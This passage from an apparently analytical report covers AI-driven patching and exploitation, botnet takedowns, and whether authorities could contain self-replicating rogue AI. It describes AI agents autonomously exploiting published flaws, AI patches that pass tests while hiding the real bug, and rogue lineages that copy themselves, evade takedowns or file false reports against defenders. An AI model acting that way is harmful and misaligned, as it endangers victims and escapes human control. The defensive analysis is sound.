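EasyEquities, a South African investment platform, shows how long the last stage can take. Its owner, Purple Group, says it identified the intruder and closed the way in on 25 November, the day of the break-in. The platform still stayed offline for about a week, according to Head Topics' *EasyEquities Cyber Attack Forensics Delayed by Insurer Protocols*. The insurer's rules slowed the appointment of a forensic firm, and replacing the platform's security keys was so complicated that the chief executive called it a blind spot. He also said no human could have carried out the attack alone, which is the only public sign that AI was involved. Hutchins's advice that a company should be able to replace all its credentials on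 command would have shortened this stage, whoever the attacker was. Because the company had already found the intruder, an assistant in the security operations center would not have shortened it.

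## Automated patching and the race to exploit published fixes

A patch removes the flaw that let an intruder in, whereas triage and containment deal with an intruder who is already inside. AI systems can now write a patch in under an hour. But a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so it protects only the machines that install it before an attack arrives.

### Finding, proving and fixing a flaw

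The largest test of automated patching so far was the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The systems of seven teams worked for about 143 hours, without human help, on copies of real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Most of the flaws were new ones modeled on old ones, so that the language models could not remember them from training. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used the teams' code and the organizers' records to work out how the systems operated. Most of them took four steps:

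1. **Find.** All seven ran fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of altered inputs to another program and watch for crashes. Random changes rarely produce a valid spreadsheet or compressed file, so language models wrote scripts that did. Most teams also had models read the code for likely errors.
2. **Prove.** The system had to produce an input that triggered the flaw every time.
3. **Fix.** A language model received the crash report, searched the code for the cause and wrote a change. If the change failed, the model got the error message and tried again.
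4. **Test.** The system rebuilt the program and checked that the crashing input no longer worked. Six of the seven also ran the program's own tests, and two let a fuzzer look for a way around the fix.

A fix earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Both lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, gives the deadline as 6 or 12 hours, depending on the task.

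The teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced 77 and 61 percent, based on a count of 70 planted flaws, and later corrected the count to 63. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37 percent and patched 25 percent.

In DARPA's AIxCC competition, patches took 45 minutes on average. The average cost was $152 per task, but a task could be any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw exists or a verdict on a bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. Several teams often paid to fix the same flaw, so one system working alone should cost less.

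Reliability decided much of the ranking. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through, and another crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have placed in the top three if it had kept running.

### Fixes that pass the tests but are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler AI agents the proofs for all 63 flaws and asked them for patches. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws. Human reviewers rejected its patches for 20 of those 53 flaws and the other agent's patches for 26 of 57.

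Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a loop never ended, for example, the agents tended to cap the number of repetitions. Other patches changed what the program did. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, which no test covered.

Running the language models in this experiment cost $341. The human review took two person-weeks, or about 44 minutes for each of the 110 cases, which is about the same time the contest systems took to submit a patch. Both agents used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but automated tests still can't catch a change in behavior that nobody thought to test for.

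The contest's two best teams had patch accuracies of 84 and 79 percent, while the third and fourth had 32 and 23 percent. The fifth, which ran a fuzzer on each patch for five minutes, made no wrong patches, though Zhang and colleagues think the particular flaws it patched also helped. Unlike in contests that score attack and defense together, no opponent attacked the patches.

### How many fixes maintainers accept

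Outside a contest, a program's maintainers, often volunteers, decide whether to adopt a fix. The finalists found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, and they patched 12. DARPA then offered up to $1.4 million for fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and collected $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

Companies have built similar systems and report their own results. Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by the end of its research phase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that maintainers had accepted "many" of its patches, all of which people at Google had reviewed first. The acceptance rate cannot be calculated from the 72 fixes without knowing how many were submitted. In July 2026 Google opened CodeMender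 to customers. *Google makes CodeMender available in its Gemini security models* (Tarre, 2026) notes that it now tries out an attack in an isolated environment before it proposes a fix, and that developers still decide whether to adopt the change.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, ran a larger search. Its system NOVA found 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, and only 85 of them were already public (Zou, 2026, *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*). NOVA also drafts patches, but the company's headline figures count flaws found rather than fixes adopted. In its own products, the company found 75 flaws in a month, compared with its usual 5 to 10, and has patched them all, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026).

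Fixes to other people's code depend on its maintainers having time to check them. NOVA's 2,740 findings in PHP, a language for building websites, came from 17 projects, an average of about 161 each. If a maintainer needed 44 minutes to check each fix, as the reviewers of the contest flaws did, checking one project's share would take about three working weeks.

### From advisory to first victim in PaperCut

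A patch usually changes code close to the flaw, so an attacker who compares the old and new versions can go straight to the changed lines instead of searching the whole program. Security researchers call a flaw with a published fix an n-day, and one that the maker doesn't know about a zero-day.

On 27 August 2026 the maker of PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, published an advisory about two flaws. Together they let an outsider without a password run commands on the server. Four days later an attacker went to work on them with AI agents, and GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through a network of decoy systems, reconstructed the day:

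| Time on 31 August (UTC) | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 14:44 | Created a workspace and downloaded the advisory and both versions of the software |
| 15:54 | Compared the versions and developed attacks |
| 16:09 | Built a tool that listed 462 possible targets |
| 16:35 | Set up a practice network with a vulnerable server |
| 18:39 | Broke into the first real victim, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Confirmed administrator control of that victim's whole network |

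The first break-in came 3 hours and 55 minutes after the start. The next morning the attacker launched hundreds of agents, which got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised installations in 48 countries, nearly half of them in education. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The attacker took login credentials from 280 of the 440 installations but won control of the whole network at only 12 organizations, taking between 5 and 144 minutes each time. GreyNoise adds that the attacker didn't follow up every break-in, so the agents may have been able to take over more than 12 networks. At least once, a Cloudflare web firewall stopped the attack.

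A person was also involved. At 16:04 the software asked the attacker for permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reconstructs an AI-assisted campaign against the same two flaws and describes user interruptions, blocked attempts and waves of retries.

The four hours cover only the time this attacker spent working, and defenders had had the advisory for four days. Other attackers were already exploiting PaperCut when the flaws became public, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026). Sensors run by the security company watchTowr recorded complete attacks in the early hours of 31 August, before the attacker in GreyNoise's account had created a workspace. Rapid7 also noted on 1 September that the vendor had put out a third release, so some customers who patched at once may have had to patch again.

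Four hours is a reasonable guess at a rogue lineage's adaptation time A when a useful advisory has just appeared. The time would be longer if no person were steering the lineage, and shorter if another attacker had already published a working attack.

### An agent that watches for fixes

The worm built by Guan and colleagues exploited recent flaws using documents that the researchers had put in its library, whereas a system that Google calls exploit_agent found the information it needed by itself. Google's researchers discovered exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet, and reported it in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the system ran around the clock, comparing popular website software before and after each security fix. It worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack and launched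 it at sites that still ran the old version. Nobody had to approve the attacks. Google says it had not seen attackers do this without a human in the loop before.

Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* points out that Google did not show that every attack worked or that every stage of each intrusion ran by itself. The server did hold data stolen from victims. Google also says that such tools are easier to detect than careful human intruders, and that the models behind them invent details and sometimes whole targets. Google has a commercial interest as well, since its public summary calls defense at human speed unfeasible and then recommends the company's own security products, including CodeMender.

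Published flaws seem to be where AI helps attackers most, because the model only has to read two versions of the code and some release notes. Google's counts of newly disclosed flaws and of attacks exploiting them both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attacks on zero-days rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, though August alone had 22. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 90 for 2025. But if disclosures and attacks doubled together, attackers may be exploiting about the same share of flaws as before and have more to choose from.

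### Time to exploit and time to install

The most alarming estimate of attackers' speed comes from the Zero Day Clock, an online dashboard. It puts the average time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack at one week in 2025 and one day in 2026, and predicts one minute for 2027, Infosecurity Magazine reports. For that prediction to hold, the time would have to fall by a factor of 1,440 from 2026 to 2027, compared with a factor of seven from 2025 to 2026.

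An average of this kind can also mislead because it leaves out flaws that nobody has attacked yet, which shortens the figure for recent years. Suppose attackers exploit two flaws, one a day after disclosure and the other after 200 days. The average is one day if counted in the first month, but about 100 days if counted a year later. Unless the clock corrects for this, part of the drop in 2026 will disappear as slower attacks come in.

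The measured time to exploit also depends on the starting point. Attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell, a flaw disclosed in October 2026, 19 minutes after it became public, but Amazon had detected an attempt four days earlier. The time to exploit for this flaw could therefore be recorded as 19 minutes, zero or minus four days.

Organizations take far longer to install fixes, with an industry average of 55 days according to Zou. Palo Alto Networks sells an alternative to waiting, and Network World instead describes the 55 days as the time organizations used to have before widespread attacks began, but the figure is still useful as a rough estimate of installation time.

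If attackers need a week to exploit a published fix, a machine patched on day 55 is exposed for 48 days. If they need a day, it is exposed for 54. The sevenfold speedup adds only 13 percent to its exposure. Faster attacks matter more to organizations that patch quickly. The hypothetical hospital, which installs fixes within a day, would be safe from an attacker who needs a week, but exposed for up to 20 hours to one who needs four hours.

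### When faster patches widen exposure

AI can cut the time needed to write a patch from weeks to 45 minutes, but it does not shorten the 55 days that installation takes. It also means patches are published sooner, and attackers can then use them to locate flaws they would otherwise have had to discover independently.

To see when that is a bad trade, let q be the chance that attackers find an unpublished flaw on their own within a year, and assume the worst case, in which they find it on the first day. Let p be the share of published fixes that attackers turn into attacks, E the days they need to do so, and I the days a machine takes to install the fix. The expected days of exposure in the first year are

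365q if nobody publishes a fix, and p(I − E) if somebody does.

We assume that p is 10 percent and E is one day. A low guess for q is 0.6 percent, the share of NOVA's findings that also appeared in public sources.

| Situation | Expected days of exposure in the first year |
|---|---|
| No fix, and attackers rarely find the flaw (0.6%) | 2.2 |
| No fix, and attackers often find the flaw (5%) | 18.3 |
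| Fix installed after 55 days | 5.4 |
| Fix installed after 7 days | 0.6 |

With the low guess, publishing a fix that takes 55 days to install more than doubles exposure in the first year. Publishing reduces first-year exposure only if installation takes less than about 23 days. With the higher guess, publishing reduces it either way. The low guess is probably too low, since attackers don't publish what they find, and Zou considers it reasonable to assume they are scanning the same software. An unfixed flaw also stays exploitable after the first year, which favors publishing in the long run. When attackers already have the flaw, as with PaperCut, a fast patch is clearly better than a slow one.

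The backlog also depends on how many fixes arrive. An organization that receives 7.5 fixes a month and takes 55 days to install each one has about 14 waiting at any moment. If it received 75 a month, the number of flaws Palo Alto Networks found in its own products, it would have about 138 waiting. One update can contain many fixes, so the work need not rise tenfold, but attackers would still have ten times as many published flaws to try.

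### Updating, blocking and rebuilding

Automatic updates directly shorten the longest delay. In the example above, a machine that installs every fix within a day is not exposed after publication. In May 2026, India's cybersecurity agency asked organizations to fix flaws already under attack on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. A 12-hour deadline is too slow for an attacker who needs four hours and starts at once, but meeting it would have beaten the attacker in GreyNoise's account by more than three days.

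An update that reaches every machine within hours spreads its mistakes just as fast, as the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages illustrate. Operators of power plants and medical equipment run customized systems on which patches are hard to test. DARPA's program manager told Cybersecurity Dive that he and these operators spend a lot of time discussing the AI systems' ability to check patches. That ability may therefore do more than the ability to write patches to shorten the delay before operators install them. Adoption is slow. Theori, the third-placed team, had agreements with fewer than five infrastructure operators.

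A virtual patch is a temporary rule that blocks traffic that would exploit a flaw, without changing the software itself. Cloudflare's firewall stopped the PaperCut attacker this way. Conventional rules are issued after a flaw is disclosed, but Palo Alto Networks now promises rules before disclosure for flaws it has found itself, according to Fierce Network's *Palo Alto*. The company claims that this reduces exposure to nearly zero, but no independent test supports the claim so far. The rules can't help against flaws that only attackers know about, or against an intruder whose traffic never passes through the firewall.

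Some flaws are also hard to describe in a rule. Only 8 percent of NOVA's findings were the crashes and resource problems that fuzzers usually catch. Much of the rest were access control flaws, such as a website letting one customer open another's invoice. A filter that doesn't know who owns which invoice can't tell the malicious request from a normal one.

Dick O'Brien of Symantec thinks organizations should measure how quickly they limit the damage instead of how quickly they patch. Eurasia Review similarly recommends approving interim restrictions in advance and leaving riskier interventions to accountable people. The hospital could decide now to take its file-transfer server offline whenever a serious flaw in it becomes public, and to restore it after the patch. It would lose a day of service for each such flaw, including those that nobody would have attacked.

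Rebuilding software with added checks can remove a whole class of flaws. Many attacks write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. CodeMender has added annotations to libwebp, a library for displaying images, that make the compiler insert checks against such writes. According to SecurityBrief US, Google says these checks would have made a 2023 flaw unexploitable in the annotated parts of the library. Attackers had used that flaw to break into iPhones without any action by the owner. With these checks, an attacker who finds another mistake of this type can at most crash the program, so the defender has one fewer flaw to patch before attackers exploit it.

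The gain is limited to memory and calculation errors, which made up 4 percent of NOVA's findings, though they make up a larger share in C and C++ programs like libwebp. Access-control flaws need different remedies, some of which have to follow each application's own rules.

A rebuilt program also has to reach the machines that run it. In October 2026 attackers disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets. Nobody has confirmed how they got in, and there is no public evidence that they used AI agents. Danfoss, which makes the refrigeration controllers, said most of those that failed were older models that no longer receive patches. Faster patch writing, automatic updates and safer code cannot help such devices. France's incident-response agency advised the owners to take the controllers' management pages off the public internet.

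## Taking down criminal infrastructure: Emotet and Lumma Stealer

Patches, firewall rules and closed-off networks protect only the organizations that use them. An attacker shut out of one organization can use the same servers, domains and hijacked computers to attack another. To take these away, defenders need help from hosting companies, domain registries, police and courts, usually in several countries. Public accounts of the operations against Emotet in January 2021 and Lumma Stealer in May 2025 show how long the main steps took and who had to agree to them.

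### Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware that stole banking details. It spread through emails with infected Word documents, and its operators later sold other criminals access to the infected computers so they could install ransomware and other malware. Those computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls remotely. *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, reports that several hundred servers around the world ran the botnet.

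The operation involved authorities in eight countries and took two years to plan, Packet Storm's *Emotet* reports. The US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes most of the steps, drawing on an affidavit, the sworn statement with which investigators ask a judge for a warrant:

1. Police outside the United States, working with the FBI, gained access to Emotet's servers. There they found the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020, some 45,000 of them American.
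2. They replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected computers regularly fetched updates from these servers, so they downloaded the police file by themselves. It cut them off from Emotet's operators.
3. The FBI identified servers that were spreading the malware, most of them hacked websites whose owners knew nothing about it. It notified more than 20 American hosting companies, and told authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of addresses there.
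4. National computer emergency teams passed on warnings to victims.

The second step reached so many machines because it used the delivery system the criminals had built. But the file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

German police then used the same channel to send an uninstaller, which ran on 25 April 2021, 88 days after the takedown was announced. In the meantime, they redirected the infected machines to their own servers to collect evidence. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of machines at roughly one million, but TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes a German police figure of more than 50,000 redirected systems. The uninstaller stopped Emotet and deleted the setting that restarted it, but left other files in place. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021)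 says it was unclear whether the uninstaller also ran on American machines.

Some observers were uneasy about police changing software on people's computers without being asked. A German blogger asked in BornCity's *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021* whether this counted as computer sabotage under German law.

Emotet returned on 14 November 2021, 291 days after its takedown. The security blog cyber.wtf (2021) recorded the first new download at 9:26 that evening, about half an hour after the file was compiled. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed Emotet on computers they already controlled.

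TrickBot had survived its own takedown in October 2020, when a group of companies disabled 94 percent of its core servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 new victims over the following 11 months. Cleaning up Emotet's victims therefore did not stop its operators, who could reach new victims through another gang's network.

If every takedown took two years to prepare and every return took ten months, the botnet would be running 71 percent of the time, according to the formula for an opponent who answers each countermeasure, C/(A + C).

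### Lumma Stealer

Lumma Stealer steals passwords, card details and cryptocurrency wallets. Its developer, who is based in Russia and calls himself Shamel, had sold access to it since at least 2022 and claimed about 400 active clients in 2023. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports more than 394,000 infected Windows computers between 16 March and 16 May 2025.

Microsoft filed its own civil case on 13 May, and a federal court in Georgia ordered action against about 2,300 domains. Infected computers used such domains to find the criminals' servers. Richard Boscovich, a lawyer at Microsoft, compares registering a domain to leasing property, which a court can take away from somebody who uses it maliciously. In an emergency, the court can rule without warning the other side, because a warned criminal would move elsewhere.

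Europol and Japan's Cybercrime Control Center had servers in their regions suspended, and six companies, including Cloudflare and the Japanese domain registry GMO, helped take infrastructure offline. The US government meanwhile seized the pages where Lumma's customers logged in, and the Justice Department gives the dates:

- On 19 May it seized two domains.
- On 20 May the operators told customers about three replacements.
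- On 21 May it seized those too.

At that pace, with each side taking one day, the login pages would be available half the time. But the government could probably move so quickly only because it already had the evidence. Building the original case takes much longer, but once investigators have shown a judge who runs a service, adding a new domain takes little extra proof.

Microsoft redirected more than 1,300 Lumma domains to sinkholes, servers that defenders run in place of the criminals' own. When an infected computer tries to contact its controller, the sinkhole records the computer's address so that the owner can get a warning. Nobody announced an uninstaller for Lumma, and the sinkholes don't recover passwords that the malware has already stolen.

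Lumma returned much faster than Emotet. The security company Trend Micro reported in July 2025 that the number of accounts attacked with Lumma had climbed back to its usual level between June and July. Shamel was still free, and his clients could presumably start again as soon as he gave them new servers.

### The takedowns of 2026

Since 2024, police forces and companies have run Operation Endgame, a campaign against the malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to victims' systems. During one week in June 2026, it disabled 326 servers and 142 domains, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). The targets were Amadey, which installs other malware; StealC, which steals passwords; and SocGholish, which spreads through fake browser updates. Investigators removed SocGholish from about 15,000 websites, according to Palmer's *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network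 Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (2026).

AI sped up the investigation of two malware programs, Amadey and StealC. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) explains that investigators questioned an AI assistant about the malware in plain English and got answers in minutes rather than the hours or days needed to work through the code by hand. They found that the two programs, written by different criminals, relied on the same infrastructure. Microsoft's lawyers could then treat both as one conspiracy under RICO, a US law against organized crime, and the company disrupted more than 200 control servers.

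Microsoft did not publish the length of the whole operation. In an operation like Emotet's, with two years of planning, using AI to cut three days of analysis to ten minutes would have saved less than half a percent of the time. The larger benefit was probably legal, because one case covered two targets. The operation also exploited a flaw in the criminals' control panel, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft and Allies Smash Shared Infrastructure of Amadey and StealC Malware*.

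In the most recent action, on 12 November, police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Of these servers, 102 belonged to StealC, less than five months after the June action. StealC's operators may have rebuilt, or investigators may have missed these servers in June. Otto also reports that police cleaned 681 hacked websites that were spreading another program, Gootloader.

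Other operations targeted services that criminals share. In January a UK court action helped Microsoft seize the domains of RedVDS, which rented out disposable virtual computers from $24 a month, Computer Weekly reports. Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA* describes the seizure of 330 domains used to get around two-step login.

### Where software saves time

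The cases allow a rough division between work that AI can speed up and decisions that people have to make:

| Step | What software can do | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link servers and malware to one group | Most of the analysis | An investigator checks the result | Minutes instead of hours or days (Microsoft) |
| Ask a host to disconnect a server | Find the host, write and send the report | The host | Depends on the host |
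| Seize a domain | Draft the affidavit and watch for replacements | A judge | One day for Lumma's replacement domains |
| Get customer records from another country | Fill in and translate the forms | Judges or prosecutors, sometimes in both countries | 8 hours to 10 days within the EU, often months elsewhere |
| Change files on victims' computers | Write and test the uninstaller | Courts or prosecutors, under each country's law | 88 days for Emotet |

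Even drafting can't be fully automated, because an affidavit is a statement under oath and an officer has to check what the software wrote and take responsibility for it.

### Warrants for remote access

In the United States, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants. An officer has to show a judge probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonably likely a search will find evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. The warrant must describe what the officer may search and seize.

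Until December 2016, a judge could generally approve searches only within one district, which made little sense for a botnet. An amendment now lets a single judge authorize remote access to computers elsewhere if suspects have used technology to hide a computer's location. The same applies if the investigation concerns computers that were damaged without authorization and are spread over at least five of the 94 federal districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant.

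The FBI used such warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 to delete PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,200 American computers. French police had taken over a server that could order PlugX to delete itself. As with Emotet, investigators needed both permission and a technical way in, and the criminals' own software provided the second.

An American warrant does not give the FBI authority over computers in other countries. In the Emotet investigation, police therefore replaced files only on servers in their own jurisdictions, and infected computers around the world downloaded the replacements.

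### Evidence from other countries

Under mutual legal assistance, the traditional procedure, a prosecutor sends a request to a central office, which passes it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against the treaty and their own law, and then a local court usually orders the company to hand over the data. The European Commission estimates that the process takes ten months on average.

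The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, removes most of these stages between member states. A judge can send an order directly to a provider's representative in another member state, and a prosecutor can do the same for basic customer records. The provider has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. A separate order can require the provider to preserve data for 60 days so that a suspect can't delete it in the meantime. Companies outside the EU that offer services there must also appoint a representative.

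For sensitive data, such as the contents of messages, the authority usually has to notify the provider's country as well. That country can object within 10 days, or 96 hours in an emergency. Denmark, which took part in both Endgame actions of 2026, is outside the regulation.

The regulation covers only evidence. Police can use an order to learn who rented a server, but not to make the host switch the server off or delete anything. The 8-hour deadline might apply if a rogue lineage were shutting down a hospital, but probably not if it were quietly using stolen computing power.

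### What the delays protect

These procedures protect innocent people. Most of the servers that spread Emotet belonged to third parties, whose websites could have shut down if investigators had seized the machines outright. They instead limited themselves to what the criminals had installed and left the owners' information alone. Another country's right to object protects its residents from foreign police, who may be investigating something that is legal there.

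Courts make mistakes too, particularly when they hear only one side. In June 2014 a federal court in Nevada let Microsoft take over more than 20 domains from No-IP, which gives home internet connections a fixed name. No-IP was not told beforehand. Microsoft meant to block only the addresses criminals were using, but a technical error also cut off legitimate customers, millions by No-IP's account. Microsoft returned the domains within days. A hearing where No-IP could explain how its service worked might have prevented the outage, but it would also have warned the criminals.

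Boscovich describes a compromise for repeat offenders, in which the court appoints a monitor who keeps watching after the case ends. When a new domain meets the court's criteria, Microsoft can get a telephone hearing within 24 to 48 hours. This is close to pre-authorized action because the judge approves the criteria in advance and the monitor checks each case.

### The faster private route

A hosting company, domain registrar or AI developer can suspend a customer without a court order, because its terms of service ban malware and fraud. It can act within minutes of a convincing report, whatever country the customer is in.

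Microsoft has automated this route using copyright law. Malware for Windows usually calls functions that Microsoft wrote, and Microsoft treats criminal use of them as a breach of its license. It sends notices under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act to the companies hosting the criminals' servers. Microsoft calls this "rapid, repeatable enforcement" that needs no formal lawsuit. Boscovich says providers have to act immediately because the penalties are high, but ignoring a notice is a legal risk rather than an offense in itself. The law protects providers from copyright claims if they remove the material promptly.

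The legal basis is weaker than Boscovich suggests. He cites Google v. Oracle, but in that 2021 case the Supreme Court only assumed, without deciding, that copyright covers such functions, and it ruled for Google because its copying was fair use. The method also has gaps as a defense against rogue AI. Boscovich acknowledges that Microsoft can't compel companies abroad to comply, and a rogue AI running on Linux, as most GPU servers do, would not need Microsoft's functions.

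Automated takedown notices are often wrong. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from 108 million copyright requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4 percent targeted material that clearly was not the work in question, and 28 percent raised doubts about their validity. If abuse reports had the same 4 percent error rate, a batch of 2,300 domains, the number in the Lumma case, would contain more than 90 mistakes. Investigators who have found a particular malicious program on a server should make far fewer mistakes than software that matches film titles, but nobody has published a comparable figure for them.

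Some senders of takedown notices lie, for instance to remove a competitor's page or an article they dislike. A customer who objects to a copyright notice in the US may have to wait 10 to 14 business days before the provider restores the material. That delay can hurt a legitimate business but matters little to a criminal, who moves to another host. The law makes people liable for knowingly false notices, but this does little to deter anonymous senders. A rogue lineage could also send false reports about the defenders' own servers.

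Mistakes providers make when enforcing their own terms can be just as hard to correct. In 2019 the hosting company DigitalOcean locked out a two-person French startup after an automated system flagged a sudden burst of new virtual machines, which the startup was using for a routine data job. DigitalOcean restored the account, locked it again, and refused to reinstate it until the founder's complaint spread on Twitter. A rogue AI lineage copying itself onto rented machines would produce the same pattern, so a host would need a similar rule to stop it.

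False positives would outnumber correct suspensions unless the rule were extremely accurate. Suppose a host has a million customers, 100 of whom are rogue agents, and the rule catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest. The host would suspend 99 rogue agents and about 1,000 innocent customers. It could first stop flagged accounts from creating new machines and leave their existing ones running while a person reviews each case. That would prevent further copies on that host with much less harm to innocent customers, although the copies already running could still attack other machines.

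The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give customers reasons for a suspension, but only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, must run an internal complaints system.

### Copies on rented and stolen machines

Police could use Emotet's own control servers to disable it. A rogue lineage in which every copy carries its own model has no such servers. Seizing one copy's machine would not affect the others, and there may be no update channel for sending an uninstaller. Investigators would have to look for something the copies share, such as a payment account, a supplier of computing power or a place where they exchange messages.

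The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) considers agents that use a model that an AI company runs and copy only the text files defining their character and instructions, about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent can copy itself in seconds, but the AI company can stop every copy that uses its service. The essay warns that the agents could switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, or disguise their requests. For example, an American AI company could not have cut off the PaperCut attacker, whose agents ran on a Chinese model.

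AI copies that run on their own weights need a machine with a suitable GPU. If they rent it, the host can disconnect them, and payment leaves a trail. If they steal it, its owner is a victim, and removing the copy without the owner's help requires a warrant or its equivalent in each country.

Tracing copies from one machine to the next would be slow even under the new EU rules. Suppose each server's records reveal only the next server, and each request for records takes 8 hours, the emergency deadline. A lineage that moved every 54 minutes, as in the four-country laboratory chain, would make almost nine more hops during each request, so investigators would never catch up. With the ordinary 10-day deadline, it would make about 267. If each generation took 33 hours, as in the slower experiment, investigators would gain on the lineage with 8-hour answers but fall about six generations further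 behind with each 10-day request. Searching for all copies at once by a common feature would work better.

Takedowns also have to be frequent. If a population doubles every D days and authorities act every T days, each action must remove at least

1 − 2^(−T/D)

of the population to stop it growing. With a doubling time of three days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's guess, the shares are:

| Days between takedowns | Share each must remove |
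|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 30 | 99.9% |

Removing 94 percent of such a population once would set it back by about four doublings, or 12 days. TrickBot's opponents disabled that share of its core servers. Growth would slow as suitable machines ran out, as it did in the laboratory, so these figures describe the early phase. Takedowns also help most in that phase, and *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosts, AI companies and payment services plan their responses before such agents appear.

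### Whether authorities could shut most of them down

METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, judged in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) that authorities could not practically shut down most rogue agents if the agents spread over many hidden clusters of computers and used known methods of staying anonymous.

Critics of this view raise two main objections. The first is that although agents can earn money through crime, it is easy to stop them from buying computing power with it, because few companies sell powerful GPUs and those companies could check their customers. The second is that growth makes agents visible, since a population that does more work sends more traffic, spends more money and leaves more victims.

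Defenders of METR's view reply that customers can rent powerful machines with almost no identity checks, and that nobody tracks the many gaming and data-center GPUs already sold. Agents could also pay people to buy hardware or set up companies. If dozens or hundreds of cells each arranged their own security, finding one would not expose the rest. These defenders concede that governments could keep rogue agents away from most of the world's GPUs, and claim only that eliminating every cell would be hard.

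The takedowns give some support to the objection about payment. RedVDS shows that renting machines anonymously is cheap, but also that one seizure can disrupt every customer of a careless supplier. RedVDS rented out ordinary virtual computers, though, while GPUs cost far more and come from fewer sellers. Checking the identity of GPU customers would therefore be a cheaper defense than tracking down clusters one by one, provided most countries with data centers required it. It would not prevent the use of stolen machines, but those rarely have powerful GPUs, which limits the lineage to small models for now.

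Investigators could see Emotet, Lumma and Gootloader operating, but still needed years to gather evidence and coordinate countries. Researchers knew of Emotet for seven years before police disabled it, and Lumma's developer advertised openly for about three. Gootloader had been causing losses since 2018 when police seized its servers in November 2026. A self-copying AI would probably get more urgent attention than a password stealer, and governments have emergency powers that police did not use in these cases. Nobody has yet tested whether warrants, hosting companies' abuse desks and foreign prosecutors could keep pace with an AI population that doubles every few days.

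## Automated defenses that cause outages: CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Courts and hosting companies move slowly partly to avoid harming innocent customers. Security companies face fewer such checks and can change the defenses on millions of machines within minutes. CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025 sent out faulty changes this way, causing outages that disrupted hospitals, airlines and a large share of the web.

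### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error crashes the whole computer instead of a single program.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to volunteers, then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out smaller files containing patterns of suspicious behavior for the existing sensor to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these files did not yet go out in stages, and the customers' choice of version did not apply to them.

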